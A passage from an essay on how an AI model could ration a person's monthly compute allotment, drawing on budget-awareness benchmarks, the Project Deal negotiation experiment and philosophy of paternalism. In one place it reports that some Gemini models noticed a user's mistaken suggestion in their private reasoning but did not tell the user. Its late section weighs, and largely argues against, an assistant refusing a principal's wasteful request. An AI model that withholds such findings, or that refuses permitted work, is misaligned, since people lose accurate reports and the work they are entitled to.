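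She gives up less by keeping a reserve if the lease and the letter can wait. The assistant can do the most valuable part of every job first, leave the last 10 units on the lease and on the letter until the end of the month, and finish them then if nothing urgent has come up. The expected total is 912, compared with 870 if the reserve can only be used for emergencies and 840 with no reserve. She would need a smaller reserve if she could draw on other people's allotments.

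Suppose she has 40 units left over on the last day of the month and no new use for them. Using them on the appeal would raise its chance of success from 60% to 70%, a gain of 100, or 2.5 per unit. If the units are about to expire, the assistant should do the work. If she can bank them, it should do the work only if she expects a unit to be worth less than 2.5 later. If she expects a unit to be worth 4 next month, the 40 banked units would be worth 160, more than the 100 from using them now.

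### Falling prices and when to save

AI is getting cheaper so quickly that waiting might seem worthwhile for almost any task. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

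The main figures on falling prices cover three years and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate of decline since late 2021. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles, and nobody has measured the rate for benefits appeals. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall for a given benchmark level at 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at 5-fold a year, a sum of money would buy about 14% more of the same work after a month. At 13-fold, it would buy about 24% more.

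She gets the full benefit of waiting only if her credits are denominated in money and can be banked. Banked tokens and chip time gain from better models but not from lower prices. That gain could still be a large part of the benefit, since Roodman and Bye find that AI has been getting cheaper six times faster than computing power. If her tokens are resaleable and their market price is falling, she can sell now, keep the cash and buy more tokens later. If her units expire, she can only put off a job until the next allotment arrives.

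Even money credits may not be worth saving routinely, because her future allotments will buy more too. On the appeal, going from 10 units to 20 adds 15 percentage points, and so does going from 20 to 40. On a job like that, an extra unit of work is worth about half as much when she is already doing twice as much. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a credit buys twice as much after a little over three months. But if her new credits also buy twice as much by then, each extra unit is worth about half as much, so a saved credit is worth about the same as one she spends today.

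Saving therefore makes most sense for irregular needs, or for a particular job that can wait. At a decline of 47% a quarter, a lease check that takes 20 units' worth of credits now would take about 10.6 in three months. At a shadow price of 2.75, the 9.4 units saved are worth about 26. If she would lose more than that by waiting, perhaps because the landlord wants a signature this week, the assistant should check the lease now.

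How much a person saves by waiting also depends on how long models have had the capability. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter when models first reach it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Waiting therefore saves more on work that only the newest models can do than on routine work such as filling in a form, which older models already do cheaply.

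### When someone is working against you

The value of effort in a negotiation or a lawsuit also depends on what the other side does. In a simple model that the economist Gordon Tullock popularized, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the woman uses *x* units in a dispute with her landlord and he uses *y*, her chance is *x* / (*x* + *y*).

Suppose a deposit worth 250 to each of them is at stake and her shadow price is 2.5. Another unit raises her chance by about *y* / (*x* + *y*)². She should stop when 250 times that amount falls to 2.5, which gives *x* = 10√*y* − *y*.

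| Landlord's units | Her best amount | Her chance of winning | Value to her after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 160 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 62.5 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As a landlord's determination increases, she should at first match it, then cut back, and finally give up. An assistant that did the same amount of work on every deposit dispute would often do too much or too little.

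The landlord also chooses how many units to use. If each unit is as large a sacrifice for him as for her, they each use 25 and she wins half the time. If it is a quarter as large for him, he uses 64, she uses 16, and her chance drops to 20%. A fall in AI prices could have this effect if he buys tokens with money while she has a fixed number of them. Under these assumptions, better AI models would help both sides equally and leave her chances unchanged. The same allotment could therefore become more useful for letters and forms but less effective in disputes.

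Real disputes depend on facts as well as effort, and a dated photograph showing the flat undamaged may settle this one with little compute. The landlord can also force her to use more. Two hundred pages of documents from his lawyer might contain about 130,000 tokens, more than her entire 80-unit allotment covers, even if only a few pages matter. Her assistant should search the documents before deciding what to read in full. It should also keep her balance private, since an opponent who knew it was low could prolong the dispute until she had no compute left.

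### An experiment with stronger and weaker negotiators

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people in the same market have unequal assistants. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. A Claude agent with $100 then traded for each of them, posting listings, haggling and closing deals without human intervention.

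The agents traded in four parallel markets. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals totalling just over $4,000. The participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after answering a survey.

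In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Among items that sold at least twice across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was 12 or 13% of the price. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

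The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't significantly change prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who did so.

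The participants were volunteers from one company, trading small items with colleagues. The experiment varied the strength of the model but didn't measure the effect of one agent doing more work than another. But a larger model generally uses more compute per token, so for someone on an allotment, choosing a model is partly choosing how much compute to use. Under the stopping rule, she should use the stronger model for a sale if the roughly $2.70 it adds is worth more to her than the extra compute. She can't learn this from experience if worse deals look just as fair, so the assistant has to estimate the difference for her.

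If both sides upgrade to stronger models, the seller gains $2.68 and the buyer takes back $2.45, so the price ends up only 23 cents higher. Part of what a stronger negotiator gains for its principal is therefore someone else's loss, and both sides may end up paying for stronger models with little change in the price. The extra deals, by contrast, benefit both sides, because both want the sale.

### Whose values go into the sum?

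The numbers have to come from the principal, who may never have put a value on winning an appeal. Horvitz (1987) faced a similar problem in early work on medical software, described in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. He separated the value of a result from the resources used to reach it, and worked with physicians to find out how they weighed speed, accuracy and clarity of explanation against one another.

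A short interview can miss a lot, though. The interviews in Project Deal took less than 10 minutes, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A longer interview would use more of her allotment.

Rough values are often good enough. If the assistant considers only the amounts of work in the table, 40, 20 and 20 remains the best split for any value of the appeal between about 133 and 2,400. If it can also choose amounts in between, the upper limit drops to 1,200, but keeping the split loses little when the appeal is worth somewhat more than that. At a true value of 2,000, the best split would be 60 units on the appeal and 10 on each of the others, which would give her a total of 1,480, while the original split would still give her 1,440.

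Missing a job altogether does much more damage than misjudging what a job is worth. Suppose the letter is worth 3,000 to her and the assistant thinks it is worth 300. Using the amounts in the table, the original split loses her only 30 out of a possible 1,680. But if the assistant doesn't know about the appeal and divides the compute between the lease and the letter, she gets only 278 out of a possible 840. Asking her whether she'll need help with anything else this month may therefore be more useful than asking how much the letter is worth to her.

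The assistant should also be careful not to replace her values with its own. It may know that the appeal involves more money, but she may care more about getting back to work. If she says the letter comes first, the assistant can tell her what that would mean for the appeal and then follow her ranking.

### The cost of working it out

The other main objection is that deciding how much to think takes thinking too. Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it. An agent that worked out the best amount of thinking would first have to decide how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that if an agent already reasons well,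 perfect reasoning about how to reason will probably do worse than none, since it uses more computation to reach the same solution.

The three jobs show when the compute spent on estimates becomes a serious loss. An ordinary program can sort the blocks by value with almost no compute, but somebody has to estimate the chances of success. If the estimates take 2 units per job, 74 units remain, and the best split of those gives 822. At 10 units per job, 50 remain and the total falls to 720, barely more than the 700 she would get if the assistant put everything into the appeal without any estimates. At 20 units per job, only 20 remain for the work, and the total falls to 450, far below that 700.

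Simple rules can do well. Splitting the 80 units equally requires no estimates and gives about 753, or 90% of the best total. Giving each job 20 units and the last 20 to whichever job she says matters most gives the best total of 840.

Some simple rules can waste the person's compute. The economist Herbert Simon proposed "satisficing", which means stopping at the first option that is good enough. If the assistant treats a 60% chance as good enough and starts with the appeal, it rightly stops after 40 units. But if it starts with the letter, it will use all 80 units without getting above a 40% chance.

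A developer can work out such rules in advance. Russell and Subramanian propose looking for the best program for a given machine and range of tasks, without requiring it to find the best computation every time. The developer does this search once, and many users benefit.

Planning the work itself can deserve a large share of the compute. In one of Horvitz and Breese's models, each second of planning adds the same amount to the speed of the later work. In the simplest case, where a program can make no progress without a plan, it should spend as long planning as working.

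Two recent systems apply something like the stopping rule with little computation. In the first, from *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a model scores the progress of each line of inquiry and chooses the next one to pursue at random, favoring higher scores. It raises each score to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of the budget left. If two leads score 0.8 and 0.4, the agent is twice as likely to follow the better one at the start, and 16 times as likely when a quarter of the budget remains. In tests on questions that needed several steps of research, this method did better on a small budget than sampling many separate attempts did with four times the resources.

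*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using a shadow price. During training, it runs a task twice from the same point, with a short reasoning allowance and then a long one, and compares the final results and the total processing. A small controller learns from these pairs when longer reasoning is likely to help and what price to put on the remaining budget. In use, it allows the longer reasoning only if the predicted benefit is at least as large as that price. The controller has fewer than 5,000 trainable parameters, but it also needs a separate model to process the record of the job.

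On programming problems, the agent solved 73.8% with the controller and 73.0% when it always reasoned at length, and the controller roughly halved the tokens the main model used. Always reasoning at length did better on one of three memory tests. However, the budget in these experiments covers a single task, so the controller accounts only for what later steps of that task might need. It could ration reasoning well on the job letter and still use units that the benefits appeal needed more.

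## How well current models manage a limited budget

To apply the stopping rule, an assistant has to judge, while it works, how much more compute a task will take and whether it can finish with what is left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) calls this ability budget awareness. It is different from both skill at the task and thrift. An agent can do a task well but estimate its compute needs badly, and an agent that always works briefly may have no idea whether the next task needs 2,000 tokens or 200,000.

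### Estimating the cost before starting

An assistant that asks a person to approve a large job needs to estimate how many tokens the job will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to predict their token use on each of 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real bug reports. The models could look through the code before answering. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relationship. Every model tended to underestimate its use, especially how much text it would have to read.

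Managing a budget is difficult partly because token use varies between attempts at the same problem. When a model tried a problem four times, its largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the smallest run to the second smallest and then levelled off. In the larger runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. An assistant that estimates token use honestly would therefore give its principal a range.

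Estimates also use tokens. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens on predicting as on doing the task, GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many, and two older Claude models used more than twice as many. Suppose a person would turn down one job in ten after seeing the estimate. Over ten equal jobs, estimates that each took a third of a job's tokens would use more than three jobs' worth of compute to avoid one job. At 6%, they would use 0.6 of a job's worth, which could be worthwhile.

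### Correcting the estimate along the way

A bad first estimate does less harm if the agent corrects it as it works. Lin and colleagues tested such corrections by replaying finished work. They first had an agent do a task without enforcing a budget, and recorded each step and how much it used. They then showed the same model its record up to each step in turn and asked how much more the task would need. The model had to give a range or answer "impossible", meaning it could not succeed within the limit. They checked each answer against the rest of the record.

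The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, with a limit of 160 turns
- a simulated warehouse, where the agent manages stock for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and storage space

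Success at a task only weakly predicted the quality of the estimates. The correlation was about 0.35, so differences in success account for only about 12% of the variation in quality. The paper reports this figure for the cost ranges in one place and for the feasibility judgments in another, so it is evidence of a weak link but not of the link's exact strength. On the search questions, Opus had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true remaining cost. Sonnet succeeded on 71.1% of the questions, and 36.5% of its ranges contained the true remaining cost.

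All the models were optimistic, and weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. In each of the 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. Seeing more of the work didn't reliably help. Gemini's score for judging feasibility on Sokoban was 22 points higher over all steps than at the first step alone, while Qwen's on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

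The models wasted the most compute by predicting failure too late. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their confidence dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. On a benefits appeal with a 40-unit budget, that would mean using about 32 units before the assistant's confidence dropped sharply.

Training helps with part of this. On Sokoban, training on examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating a range was harder. After further training by trial and error, 47% of the model's ranges contained the amount actually used, up from 10.5%. Models trained in one environment kept only 17 to 36% of the original score in another, so an assistant that handles appeals, leases and job letters might need practice at estimating each kind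 of task.

Simple arithmetic is sometimes a good substitute for a model's forecast. In the warehouse task, a formula that assumed spending would continue at its past rate often predicted the remaining monetary cost as accurately as the models did, though the models were usually better at predicting storage space. An ordinary program can run such a formula with almost no compute. However, the formula requires the number of steps in the job, which was always 12 in the warehouse task but can't be known in advance for a benefits appeal.

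### When giving up early pays

Even imperfect warnings can save compute. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms, as a share of checks on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
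| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 2.2% |

False alarms lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on the search questions, where runs were too short for a warning to help. The savings were probably this large, even though the models detect failure so late, because a single "impossible" ends the run, even if the model's next prediction would have been optimistic again.

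Whether a person with little compute should accept this trade depends on how much the job is worth to her. Suppose a job takes 20 units whether it succeeds or fails, and half of such jobs fail. Stopping early saves an average of 2.8 to 6.4 units. At the shadow price of 2.75 from the three-job example, the saved units are worth about 8 to 18. On a lease check worth 200 to her, the lower success rate reduces the expected value by between 3 and 8, so stopping early is usually a good trade. On an appeal worth 1,000, the reduction is between 16 and 42, and she would usually do better if the assistant carried on.

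If she has very little compute left and her shadow price is 10, the saved units are worth 28 to 64, and stopping early could make sense even on the appeal. But she is also the person least able to recover if the assistant stops a job that could have been finished. If it abandons a 20-unit job after 15 units and discards the work, starting again takes another 20. If it saves the work and asks her, finishing takes only 5 more, plus whatever the question uses. An assistant that judges a job impossible should therefore ask her before abandoning it, whenever she can answer in time.

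The savings don't account for the compute used to produce the warnings. In the 20-step job described earlier, the agent rereads 95,000 tokens of its own record. Asking for an estimate after each of the first 19 steps would require it to read another 95,000 tokens, while asking only after steps 5, 10 and 15 would add 15,000. Storing processed text reduces the compute needed in both cases. *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting an agent's token use while it runs, also excludes the work of preparing a forecast from the usage it predicts.

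### Telling the agent what is left

Agents can also fail by using too little of their budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (November 2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult questions that required web research. They limited how many searches an agent could make and how many pages it could open. They then added a "Budget Tracker", which gives the agent brief advice at the start on what to do when its budget is high or low. After each search or page, it shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain.

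These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, one of the sets of questions:

| Agent | Limit for each tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The agent did as well with the tracker and a limit of 10 as it did with no tracker and a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. The tracker also improved accuracy by 1 to 2.6 points for all three models on all three sets of research questions, although some of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

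At the same limit of 10, however, the tracker increased the agent's spending from 5.2 to 6.8 cents a question. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, so each additional correct answer cost 64 cents. Raising the limit to 100 without the tracker cost about $2 for each additional correct answer. The tracker is a much cheaper way to get more correct answers, but a person who values a correct answer at less than 64 cents would be better off with neither.

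The tracker helped because agents without it often stopped early with many calls left, concluding that they had found enough or were stuck. In this experiment, calls left over from one question had no other use, but someone living on an allotment can use them for the next question. An assistant that is shown a whole month's balance, along with the tracker's instruction to make the best use of it, might treat the balance as an amount to use up. It may be safer to show the assistant only the amount the current job needs.

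*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment at Meta on longer jobs. Agents had up to 1,200 calls to a model to reconstruct a computer program from its documentation and a working copy, and all of them could see how many calls remained. With GPT-5.5, an agent that chose each step as it went used about 18% of the calls and passed 63.7% of the tests. Another version added a controller that reviews progress, lists options and weighs them against the remaining budget before assigning more work. It used nearly all the calls and passed 71.5%.

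It therefore made roughly five times as many calls for a gain of about 8 points. With a smaller allowance of 400 calls, Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower with the controller (56.6%) than without it (62.7%), probably because planning took calls away from the work. Someone with a small allotment may be better served by a simpler agent.

### Paying for tools

An assistant might also have to pay for outside services, such as a database of court filings. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) took 765 tasks from an existing test of tool use and assigned made-up prices to the tools. Each task had a budget of 50 and about 20 relevant tools, which cost between 5 and 50 per use. Even when given the prices and their spending so far, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%.

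A program can block a purchase that would exceed the budget, but the agent may then run out of money halfway through. The paper proposes a planning method called INTENT, which looks ahead before each purchase:

1. A separate model simulates the rest of the job, assuming that every tool gives the agent what it wants.
2. It estimates the chance that each of those tools will really do so.
3. INTENT divides each price by that chance to allow for retries, so a tool that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20.
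4. If the total is more than the remaining budget, INTENT blocks the purchase and shows the agent the plan that would have overspent.

Adjusting the total in step 4 can also make the method more or less cautious. GPT-4.1 mini completed 63.8% of tasks within budget with INTENT, compared with 30.9% when it had only the prices. GPT-5 nano completed 76.0%, compared with 48.5%.

But INTENT used about three times as many tokens as simply telling the agents the prices. BATS, a planning and checking system that Google's researchers built around their tracker, used four to six times as many tokens in the same tests as an agent with no price information. These methods limit spending on tools and treat tokens as secondary. If tools and tokens come out of one allotment, the assistant has to count them together, or it may use more of the allotment on planning than it saves on searches.

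### Building a tool for later

A reusable tool saves compute only if it is used enough times. If a script for filling in a recurring form takes 10 units to write and saves 2 each time, it breaks even on the fifth use. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether models wait for evidence that they will need a tool again before they build it. A model meets 60 problems of eight kinds, one at a time, and may build no more than three tools. Each tool solves the current problem and all later ones of that kind. Three kinds make up about 85% of the problems, but the model isn't told this. A sensible strategy is to skip the first problem of each kind and build the tool if that kind comes up again.

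Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol first faced the choice as a game about collecting coloured balls. Of the colours they kept, they chose only 4 to 28% at first sight. When the same sequences required working scripts, they built 88 to 100% of their tools the first time they saw a kind of problem.

The models still mostly waited when they saw real problems but didn't have to write code, so the arithmetic wasn't to blame. Having to write code was enough to make three of them commit early, even when the code's correctness didn't affect the score. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed fairly selective until it had to build and run complete scripts. Wang and Xu suspect the cause is training on unrelated coding problems, where a tool written for one is never useful for the next.

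The size of the loss is less certain. In simulations of these sequences, waiting for a repeat earned 43.0 points and building at once earned 34.6. But the researchers had arranged for a rare kind of problem to appear among the first three, which puts building at once at a disadvantage. Under more neutral assumptions, waiting earned 37.0 and building at once earned 36.7. The two GPT models also ran with their reasoning turned off.

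Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide whether to build a tool and another write it. A personal assistant can also ask the principal whether they expect to need the same form again.

### Getting the price of reasoning wrong

PORA, a controller that Yan and colleagues trained to choose between short and long reasoning, adjusts its penalty for long reasoning according to the remaining budget. On the memory tests, an agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for a task and may use up to 128 (short) or up to 1,024 (long) before each action. The penalty rises when the extra tokens for long reasoning are a large share of the remaining budget, or when using them would leave too little for short reasoning at every later step.

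Accuracy depended a good deal on how high the prices were set. On one memory test of 155 questions, the agent answered 81.3% correctly with the prices the controller had learned. Halving them lowered this to 72.9%, and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%. With halved prices, the controller did worse than always reasoning at length, which scored 74.8%.

On the three memory tests, PORA beat the best competing system by 17 to 33 points, but most of that lead came from parts of the agent other than the controller that sets how long it reasons. The agent was already well ahead when it always reasoned briefly. Compared with the better of always-short and always-long reasoning, the controller gained 3 points on one test and 6.5 on another, and lost 2.6 on the third. Each kind of task also had its own controller, so none learned to compare the value of reasoning across different kinds of task.

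### Dividing one budget among several tasks

The closest experiment to the problem of the three jobs is *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026), which gave models six problems at once and a single budget for all of them. The problems covered mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles, and each set contained three easy problems, two of medium difficulty and one hard one. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit.

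The researchers also ran each problem separately with different amounts of compute, then used the results to work out which split of the budget would have given the same model the most correct answers. Comparing the model's actual score with its score under that split shows how much it loses by dividing its budget badly, rather than by being unable to solve the problems.

Across six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the calculated split of the budget did better than the models' own split in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Without tools, the models would have averaged 1.16 more correct answers out of six if they had used the calculated split. With the tight budget, Opus solved 0.60 programming problems per set, compared with 1.88 under the best split. On mathematics with tools, Opus lost no correct answers by using its own split.

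No agent could fully close this gap, because the calculation uses results known only afterwards. An equal split of the budget across problems is a more realistic comparison. With the looser budget and no tools, an equal split would have beaten the model's own division for at least three of the six models. This comparison still favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within that problem's share.

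The models' clearest mistake was working through the problems in the order they appeared. The order was random, yet when working without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first. Under the tight budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output, when an equal share would be 17%. The woman with 80 units would lose most from this habit if her lease and job letter arrived before her benefits appeal.

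With the tight budget and tools, four of the six models missed solvable problems most often because they had used the budget on other problems. With the looser budget, four models most often failed by giving up partway through a problem they had solved on its own. A general instruction to be more economical would help with the first mistake but make the second worse.

Wang and colleagues also required three models to take a quick look at every problem before spending a second step on any. All three improved at programming, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 2.60 correct answers per set to 4.10. On abstract puzzles, however, one model fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers' explanation is that running code quickly shows whether an approach is working, while a brief attempt at a puzzle reveals little. A job letter is probably more like a puzzle, because no quick test can show whether it will get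 her an interview.

Better models alone may not solve the problem. General ability, measured by an index of more than 50 benchmarks, did not predict how well a model divided its budget. However, newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested here and in *ALLOCBENCH*, and they may do better.

### From six problems to a month

In *R^3-Bench*, a model sees all six problems at the start, and each is worth one point. An assistant managing a person's compute over a month, by contrast, receives tasks one at a time, and they vary widely in importance. It also has to save some compute for tasks that may never come. The other experiments limit the budget for a single task or a single sequence of problems, and none measures what unused compute would have been worth to a person later.

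These studies also rely on tasks whose results a program or another model can grade immediately, so researchers can tell that a run was hopeless or that the fourth check of a file added nothing. A tribunal may take months to decide a benefits appeal, and even then nobody learns whether half as much work on the appeal would have led to the same decision. An assistant would get very little feedback on how much compute an appeal deserves.

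The budgets also differ from an allotment in what they count. Some limit tool calls or turns, and some count only the text the model writes. In one test described in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent is told that the task description and the replies from its software don't count toward its budget. But Bai and colleagues found that reading costs more than writing in long coding jobs, even at the discounted price for stored text. An agent that has learned to treat reading as free could stay within such a budget and still use up a large part of someone's allotment by opening a 200-page file.

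## When the principal asks for something wasteful

An assistant that estimates compute use well will sometimes conclude that a request is a poor use of the principal's remaining allotment. Its response should depend on why it judges the request wasteful. The person may have chosen a method that uses more compute than necessary, or the task may be unlikely to succeed. In other cases the task is feasible, but the assistant doubts that the result is worth the compute.

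### Three meanings of waste

Suppose a man asks his assistant to read 200 pages of his landlord's documents to find the date his lease ends. A keyword search would probably find it for a small fraction of the tokens. He only needs the date, so the assistant should search first and tell him so. If the search fails, it can still read everything.

Current models often follow a user's bad suggestion about method without objecting. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks from six existing tests. Scores fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and test, by as much as 46.7%, while the number of turns barely changed. Someone on an allotment would probably have used about as much compute for fewer results. In a customer-service test, three Gemini models usually noticed the problem in their private reasoning, but in 23 to 34% of those conversations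 they never told the user. The user was another model instructed to accept corrections, so telling it would often have been enough to fix the problem. A general warning about misguided suggestions reduced the newest Gemini model's drop in score on this test from 26.5% to 7.3%.

With a *long shot*, the assistant may know more about the odds, but only the principal knows what success would be worth. An attempt that uses 10 units at a shadow price of 2.75 gives up 27.5 of value elsewhere. If it has a 10% chance of success, it is justified when success is worth more than 275 to her. The assistant should tell her the odds and the value given up elsewhere, and let her decide. Since models tend to overestimate their chances on tasks that are failing, it should base the odds on past results where it can.

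A principal with a *doubtful aim* wants something the assistant would not have chosen for them, but has made no mistake that it could correct. The assistant should do the work, first telling them how much compute it will use if the amount is large.

A request can seem wasteful for more than one reason. Someone who asks for fifty versions of a birthday poem may be using more compute than they need to get one good poem, or they may want a different poem for each of fifty guests. It makes sense to ask about the method before questioning the aim, because a method that uses less compute may remove the need to question the aim.

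The assistant should follow the rule of asking before large jobs even when it thinks the request is excellent, because nobody can recover spent tokens. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, treats it as correct to seek confirmation before an irreversible action with serious consequences, especially one on an unusual scale.

### Is refusing paternalistic?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. A *weak* paternalist interferes only with means that would defeat the person's own ends. If a motorist cares more about safety than convenience, a weak paternalist may make her wear a seat belt. A *strong* paternalist also interferes with ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really does prefer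 the wind in his hair to safety. An assistant is at most a weak paternalist if it overrides a person's wasteful method, but a strong one if it refuses a doubtful aim.

Refusing to help can be interference when an assistant is someone's only way of using their allotment. A friend who won't help with a silly project leaves you free to carry on without him, but this assistant is more like a bank that won't let a customer withdraw her own money. The refusal amounts to a ban unless she can take her tokens to another provider, in which case she loses some time and has to explain her request again.

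The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against such bans in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that other people may advise an adult about his own affairs, and even press advice on him, but "he himself is the final judge". Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that outsiders know so little about a person's circumstances that their interference usually does more harm than good. Dworkin thinks this supports only a presumption against interfering, since outsiders are sometimes right. The second is that choosing for oneself has value even when the choice is unwise.

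The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, proposed that protecting a person from his own choice should depend on "whether the choice really is his", meaning whether he knows the facts and is free of pressure, compulsion and clouded judgment. Feinberg imagines a patient who asks for a drug that his doctor says will harm him. If the patient replies that it is harmless, he is mistaken about what he is choosing, and the state may back the doctor. If he says he wants to be harmed, the state may presume that something is wrong until there is evidence otherwise. If he says the pleasure is worth the risk, the state should usually let him choose, although an extreme risk would again raise doubts about whether the choice was voluntary.

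Philosophers call this position *soft* paternalism. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes overrule even an informed and voluntary choice.

### The case for refusing

An argument for refusing has to show more than that the request is a bad bargain. It might run like this:

1. The person cannot replace the compute.
2. They will need it later for something that matters more to them.
3. Other people may depend on it too.
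4. Their judgment is impaired when they ask.
5. The assistant can recognize all this, and refusing would do more good than a warning or a delay.

How much the first premise supports depends on how the allotment is designed. Dworkin compares justified restrictions to insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Using up one month's tokens is irreversible, but a new allotment arrives on the first of the next month. Emptying a reserve that took five years to build, or selling every future allotment at once, is much closer to the kind of decision he describes.

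If the person will need the tokens later, the assistant has a good reason to speak up. If a woman has forgotten that her benefits appeal is due on the twentieth, a reminder may be enough. If she remembers and still prefers to use the tokens today, the assistant is no longer correcting an oversight, and to refuse it would need some reason to think that she can't judge her own interests.

Impaired judgment is such a reason, and both Mill and Feinberg accept it. But excitement, drunkenness and exhaustion pass, so they are a better reason to wait than to refuse. Dworkin suggests a "cooling off" period for grave decisions that people make in states such as great fear or depression. Waiting overnight uses no compute and leaves the person free to go ahead in the morning. It does harm only if there is a deadline or the tokens are about to expire.

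The last premise is the hardest to establish. Dworkin would place a heavy burden of proof on an authority that wants to interfere, and would require it to choose the least restrictive way of achieving its purpose, even if that way is expensive or inconvenient. An assistant can nearly always do something less restrictive than refuse, such as warn the person, wait, or do a small part of the job and show the result.

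### The case against refusing

Feinberg came to describe a competent adult's authority over their own life as a kind of sovereignty. According to *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), he held that sovereignty is all or nothing, so interference is wrong even if it prevents a large harm with slight coercion. On that view, an assistant wrongs its principal whether it refuses to spend two units of compute on a joke or refuses a month-long project. Dworkin would weigh the two cases differently. He thinks a seat-belt law takes almost nothing from a motorist, while a ban on mountaineering could take away an activity central to someone's life. His approach protects important projects better than trivial ones, but it requires someone to know which projects are important.

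An assistant often won't know whether a person wants it to act without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, had fifteen people play shoppers with given tastes and budgets. Across 270 cases, they chose whether an agent should buy an item automatically, ask first, or not buy it. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the item suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were allowed, they withheld permission to buy without asking in 37 of 63 answers.

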